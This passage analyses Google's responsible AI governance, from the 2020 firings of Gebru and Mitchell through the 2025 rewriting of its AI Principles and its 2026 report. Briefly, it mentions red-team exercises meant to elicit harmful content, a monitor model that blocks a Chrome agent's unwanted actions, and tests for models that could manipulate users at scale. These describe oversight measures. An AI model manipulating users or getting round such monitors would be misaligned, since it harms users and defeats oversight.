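Gebru's former colleagues called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" in an open letter that NPR (2020) reported on 3 December. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people outside the company had signed a petition against the dismissal, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

On 16 December Alex Hanna, a researcher on the Ethical AI team, sent Pichai a letter on the team's behalf. WCLK (2020) reports that the team demanded Gebru's reinstatement. They also asked for an apology and for Kacholia's removal from their management chain. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020). Pichai had already told staff that he was looking into Gebru's departure, but Google did not reinstate her.

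Mitchell believed that discrimination had played a part in what happened to Gebru. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on allegedly discriminatory incidents. On 20 January 2021 Google said that it had suspended her and that she had triggered an internal security system. It dismissed her on 19 February for "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents. Her lawyers said that Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

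Google's stated reason for dismissing Mitchell was her handling of company files, not the paper, which she had also co-written. Most companies would investigate an employee who copied internal material in bulk. But nobody outside Google can tell whether the files were sensitive business documents, personal notes about discrimination, or both, so it is hard to judge whether dismissal was proportionate. The team had lost both of its leaders in less than three months.

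Two more employees resigned in early February over Gebru's treatment, and Bengio later left for Apple after 14 years working on AI at Google. The conference that had accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor. In March, a group of employees published another letter supporting the team and calling for stronger whistleblower protection, as VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers* reports.

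### Google's changes in 2021

The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put Croak in charge of its research on responsible AI. She would report to Dean and manage ten teams, including the Ethical AI team, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Change Review Process Of Scientist Work*. Hanna called the appointment "a betrayal" because Google had arranged it without telling the team and had not addressed the December demands.

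Dean then announced that the internal inquiry into Gebru's departure had ended. He apologised that Google had not handled the departure "with more sensitivity", and said that progress on diversity would now count in senior executives' performance reviews. This partly addressed Gebru's complaint that leaders were not accountable for their record on hiring. Google did not publish the inquiry's findings with the apology.

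Google also promised to change publication review. At a staff meeting in February, Maggie Johnson, chief operating officer of Google Research, said that approvals would become smoother and more consistent by the middle of the year, according to *Google reportedly promises change to research team after high-profile firings* (2021). Dean promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's goals and priorities. A Google source told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers, product teams and other internal experts on sensitive or commercial subjects. Such a process may be more predictable, but it gives more say to people with an interest in the result. Gebru had asked who had judged her paper, and it is unclear whether a researcher in her position would have found out under the new rules.

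Google summarised these changes in its 2021 report, in a passage that begins "after a prominent researcher left Google in the past year". It says it updated research review "to increase consistency and transparency", appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures, more than doubled its staff retention team and merged dozens of research and technical teams into one organisation. Google does not name Gebru in the passage, mention the paper or explain how the new review works. The word "left" does not indicate whether she resigned, and "a prominent researcher" refers to only one of the two leaders who had gone.

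Google reports that the merged organisation, called Responsible AI and Human Centered Technology, was "growing to 200 experts". The company had also promised to double its AI ethics team, but a year later it would not give figures for staff or funding, according to Emerging Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022). Croak said the teams were still growing. Hanna, who had left in February 2022 for the research institute that Gebru founded, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Without a starting figure, it is impossible to tell new hiring from the regrouping of existing teams under one name.

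### The Ethical AI team's work in the 2020 report

Google relied on the work of Gebru and Mitchell's team in several parts of the 2020 report. Its appendix lists four papers by Gebru, on internal auditing of algorithms, the ethics of auditing facial recognition, measures of diversity, and lessons from archives for collecting data. Counting papers by Hanna and Dylan Baker, another team member, the group contributed to at least seven of the 48 papers listed.

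The report also promotes model cards, which Mitchell and Gebru introduced with seven co-authors. Mitchell's team then persuaded Google Cloud to use them. According to Simonite, the team also helped convince Google to limit its facial recognition service to Celebrity Recognition. In the report, Google credits only its internal reviews and BSR for that decision.

In December 2020, Dean defended Google by saying that its researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the past year, out of more than 1,000 projects in total. The 2020 report gives the same figure for responsible AI papers. This is good evidence that Google funded a lot of this research, but it cannot show whether Google censored any, because the total leaves out papers that Google blocked and includes any that it softened.

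Before Gebru's departure, Mitchell had tried to save the "Stochastic Parrots" paper by telling executives that publishing it would support Google's claim that it could police itself. The 2020 report makes much the same claim, which would have been more persuasive if Google had been able to list the paper in the appendix.

### The dispute and the AI Principles reviews

Dean described the people who rejected the paper as a "cross functional team" working within the regular publication process. Neither he nor Simonite says the Responsible Innovation team was among them. There is also no sign that the paper went through the kind of AI Principles review that Carlini's deepfake paper received. The dispute is therefore not evidence that AI Principles reviewers were careless or approved harmful products.

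Google's review system depended partly on employees being willing to report problems, including problems with profitable technology. They had now seen Google order a well-known researcher to withdraw an approved paper, refuse to tell her who had objected, and end her employment when she pressed the point. Some probably became more careful about what they raised, although Google has published no figures on review requests that could confirm this.

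In 2021 the executive council took up large language models, the subject of the disputed paper. It decided that Google could cautiously continue researching them but should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. Google does not say in its 2021 report whether the council considered the paper.

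## Outside assessments and Google's reports from 2021 to 2026

Google cites two outside endorsements in the 2020 report, both for model cards. It says that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, named the cards a best practice in *Decision Points in AI Governance*, and that the cards won a Harvard Kennedy School technology award in 2020. Both came before the report, so neither is a judgement on it.

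The Berkeley study was mainly about other organisations. According to VentureBeat, Jessica Cussins Newman, a research fellow at the center, examined Microsoft's AI ethics committee, OpenAI's gradual release of its language model GPT-2, and the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. She based these case studies partly on interviews with the organisations' leaders. She also listed recent tools for putting principles into practice, and VentureBeat gives examples from IBM and Microsoft. Model cards may well be on the same list, but praise for the format does not show how well Google used it.

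### The case for and against voluntary reporting

Newman's broader argument applies to Google more directly. Companies and governments had published about 85 sets of AI principles since 2016, and by 2019 some had begun to put them into practice. Newman expected organisations to come under pressure to keep their promises, and those that seemed to fall short to face a backlash from employees, users and the public.

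The best argument for voluntary reporting is probably that a yearly account of how a company applies its published promises gives people more to hold it to than the promises alone. Google made a similar argument when it introduced its 2021 report, saying that getting AI right requires openness and transparency.

However, outsiders can only react to what they know about. Google chooses what goes into its reports, and in 2020 it left out both the sensitive topics review and its refusal to build custom credit-scoring systems. Employees are the most likely to notice such omissions. After Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs, a group of Google employees asked Congress for stronger whistleblower protection, which suggests they did not think it safe to rely on public pressure alone.

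Many more organisations have adopted responsible AI policies since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes progress as uneven and too slow to keep up with the spread of AI, but this finding is about organisations in general, not Google.

### The 2021 and 2022 reports

In its 2021 report, Google described three tiers of review, starting with specialists within product teams, then the Responsible Innovation team and other expert committees, and finally the executive council. Much of this already existed in 2020, but Google explained more of it in 2021. For example, a Health Ethics Committee had been considering difficult medical cases since 2020, though the 2020 report does not mention it. A Privacy Advisory Council checked every project for privacy problems. Google has not claimed that every project received an AI Principles review, which was for projects that an employee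 or reviewer had singled out.

Google was also more open about weaknesses. It had launched DermAssist, a tool that helps people understand skin conditions, and early tests suggested it worked well across ethnic groups. But Google acknowledged that it still needed to learn how well DermAssist worked on the darkest and lightest skin. In the 2020 report, it had raised a similar concern about Face Match but said only that it had tested for the problem.

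In 2021, Google's executive council required a full review of large language models before launch. A year later, Google reported that LaMDA, a model built for conversation, had gone through eleven AI Principles reviews. The concerns included fairness, factual errors and people's tendency to see human traits in the software. The last of these is close to the warning in "Stochastic Parrots" about fluent text. The executive council reviewed LaMDA twice in 2022 and decided to put testing and safeguards ahead of a faster launch. By Google's account, the rule had a practical effect, although Google does not explain in the report what each review changed.

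The 2022 report also describes Imagen, a model that Google held back. Imagen turns written descriptions into pictures, and reviewers worried that people would use it to make deepfakes, violent images or pornography. At first Google blocked all pictures of people, even in internal tests. Users were disappointed, particularly because other companies' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and found that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule to allow pictures of people without photorealistic faces.

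That reduced the risk of deepfakes but did not solve bias. Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting jobs. Google decided not to release it to the public without further safeguards. This case is more useful than any of the three worked examples in the 2020 report because it shows how Google changed a restriction, which test justified the change, and why Google still refused to release the model.

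Google also said its reviewers measured risk by multiplying the size of a possible harm by its likelihood and frequency. They also considered the harm of not launching, such as the loss of a tool that could help doctors diagnose disease. They distinguished a product's "inherent risk", before any safeguards, from the risk that remained after them.

Suppose reviewers scored harms from 1 to 10. A harm of 10 that occurred once in 10,000 uses would have the same expected score per use, 0.001, as a harm of 1 that occurred once in 1,000. Many people would still worry more about the rarer, more severe harm. Google said it wanted clearer standards of acceptable risk, but its explanation includes no scoring scale or limit above which a project would fail.

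In 2022 Google moved the Responsible Innovation team from Global Affairs to its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google called the move a "milestone moment" that would centralise governance across its products. Compliance staff are used to enforcing rules throughout a company, so the move may have given the reviewers more authority. It also risked focusing reviews mainly on whether products were legal, when many of the questions in AI Principles reviews went beyond the law.

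Google also began to clarify its exclusion for surveillance. After consulting BSR, it identified a minimum set of norms, including legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Under a pilot framework, reviewers considered what a system was for and whether its user was a government, a company or an individual. They then looked for safeguards, such as a contract that required customers to blur faces. Google illustrated the framework with a dataset that maps land cover from satellite images, which is not a difficult case. A little over two years later, Google dropped the exclusion.

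### The 2025 rewriting of the AI Principles

Google announced the new AI Principles on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Three headings replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, its AI lab, explained the change in a post.

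Google's *Responsible AI* argues that AI has grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies now publish their own frameworks. It also describes a global competition for AI leadership. It argues that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". The post mentions neither weapons nor the removal of the exclusions.

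Google still says that its work will be consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, that it will assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and that it will consider whether a project needs custom work or only general-purpose technology. In 2018, however, Google excluded both weapons and any surveillance that violated accepted norms, regardless of their benefits. It can now weigh the benefits of such projects against their risks, as it already did under the exclusion for overall harm.

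The argument from new frameworks is weak. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Google cites, helps organisations assess and reduce risks, but it does not set out which kinds of work a company should refuse. The argument from national security is stronger, since someone who thinks democracies need advanced AI for defence could reasonably object to a ban on weapons work. But it does not explain why Google also needed to drop its explicit exclusions for surveillance that violates international norms and for technologies whose purpose conflicts with human rights.

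Human rights groups objected within days. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argues that some uses of AI are too risky, and that armed forces relying on incomplete or faulty data could cause more civilian harm. It also predicts a race to the bottom among companies. However, it overstates Google's old rule on surveillance by describing it as a ban on AI whose main purpose is surveillance.

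NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the remaining reference to human rights in the new wording "almost meaningless". In that passage, Google promises due diligence to align its work with "user goals", social responsibility and human rights, but does not say which comes first if a customer's goals conflict with someone else's rights. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) calls the change a "dangerous precedent".

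Several critics concluded that voluntary promises are not enough. Anna Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch said so in BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons*, and a statement carried by Computer Weekly called for binding rules in place of a "facade of self-regulation". Human Rights Watch also acknowledged that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but said employees had at least been able to cite them when they objected to a project.

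Employees who object to military or surveillance work now have less to cite, and Google's reports have become less informative about such work. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 Google printed the exclusions in full, so readers could compare its conduct with a fixed standard. A report that Google complied with the present AI Principles would not show that it had stayed out of weapons or any other field.

### The 2025 and 2026 reports

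Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) came out in the same month as the new AI Principles. It follows the four parts of NIST's framework, which are to govern, map, measure and manage risks. Much of it covers testing generative AI models, such as Gemini, before and after launch. Executives with expertise in responsible AI decide on launches, but the governance chapter does not mention the Responsible Innovation team or the Advanced Technology Review Council.

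One case study covers AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact. While developing AlphaFold, Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology and national security about possible biological risks. A council of senior Google experts then reviewed the assessment. Google does not say in the case study whether any of the advice changed the model or its release.

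Another case study concerns Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download. Google says the models' safety test results were within "acceptable thresholds" but gives no scores or thresholds there. It directs readers to Gemma's model cards for an outline of the evaluations, which is more than it offered for Face Match in 2020.

The next report appeared on 18 February 2026. In *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, Richardson and King (2026) call the AI Principles the "north star" for Google's research, products and business decisions. Richardson runs trust and safety at Google, and King is responsible for similar questions at Google DeepMind.

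Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a new set of review bodies. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while applications go through central risk reviews and several other forums. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. In 2020 the executive council could stop a project, but Google does not say that the AGI Futures Council can.

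The report's main example is Gemini 3. Google tested the model against "Critical Capability Levels", the points at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm, for instance by helping with cyberattacks. Google had recently added a level for models that could manipulate users on a large scale. It published the evaluation separately, along with its reasons for judging the model safe to release.

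A second example is an AI agent in Chrome that can carry out tasks on websites. Another model checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks any that do not match what the user wants, and the user must confirm payments and social media posts. Google describes the safeguards in these examples clearly, as it did in the Face Match case, but does not say whether reviewers disagreed or whether it abandoned any feature because of the risks.

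Press comment on the 2026 report was unenthusiastic. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, thought it was largely meant to reassure users and policymakers, and noted that Google took no explicit position on copyright. PC Gamer thought it was aimed about as much at promoting AI as at preventing harm. That is a little harsh, since only four of the 16 pages are wholly about beneficial uses, such as flood forecasts and eye screening. Some of the figures for those benefits are hard to interpret. Google gives the reach of its flood forecasts as 700 million people in the foreword and more than 2 billion in a later case study. The figures may measure different things, but Google does not explain the difference.

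### Counts, refusals and outside checks

The 2020 report gave no exact number of reviews, described no rejected projects and mentioned only one outside assessment of a product. Google's later reports closed these gaps only in part:

| Report | AI Principles reviews | Projects refused or held back | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No total | Custom credit scoring | Human rights assessments |
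| 2022 | "Hundreds" in the year | Public release of Imagen | BSR's advice on surveillance norms |
| 2025 | No total | None described | Rating and certification of AI management |
| 2026 | No total | None described | Tests of Gemini 3 |

Google now reports the number of tests it runs instead of the number of reviews. Its Content Adversarial Red Team, which tries to make AI systems produce harmful content, had run more than 150 exercises by the time of the 2025 report and completed more than 350 in 2025. These figures suggest that Google was looking harder for problems, but they don't measure how often it delayed or cancelled a product after finding one.

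Google came closest to reporting its decisions as a whole in 2022, when it said in a passage on fairness consultations that most reviews ended in approval if the team followed the reviewers' suggestions. Elsewhere in the same report, it listed the possible outcomes as approval, approval with recommendations, or a more thorough reworking of the project, and did not include rejection.

Outside checks improved more. By early 2025 an outside evaluator had rated Google Cloud's AI "mature" against NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Google had also obtained certification under that standard for Google Cloud, Workspace and the Gemini app. Such checks can show that a company has sound procedures, but not whether it made the right decision about a particular product. The tests of Gemini 3 come closer to showing that, because the outside evaluators Apollo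 Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed the model itself.

Two of Google's competitors went further later in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could require narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

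Google does not say in its 2026 report how much access Apollo Research and the other evaluators had, or whether they could publish their findings. Its agreement with the UK AI Security Institute is more specific and covers access to Google's models, joint research and joint publications. The report came out months before the Anthropic and OpenAI announcements, so it cannot show whether Google has since given outside evaluators similar access.
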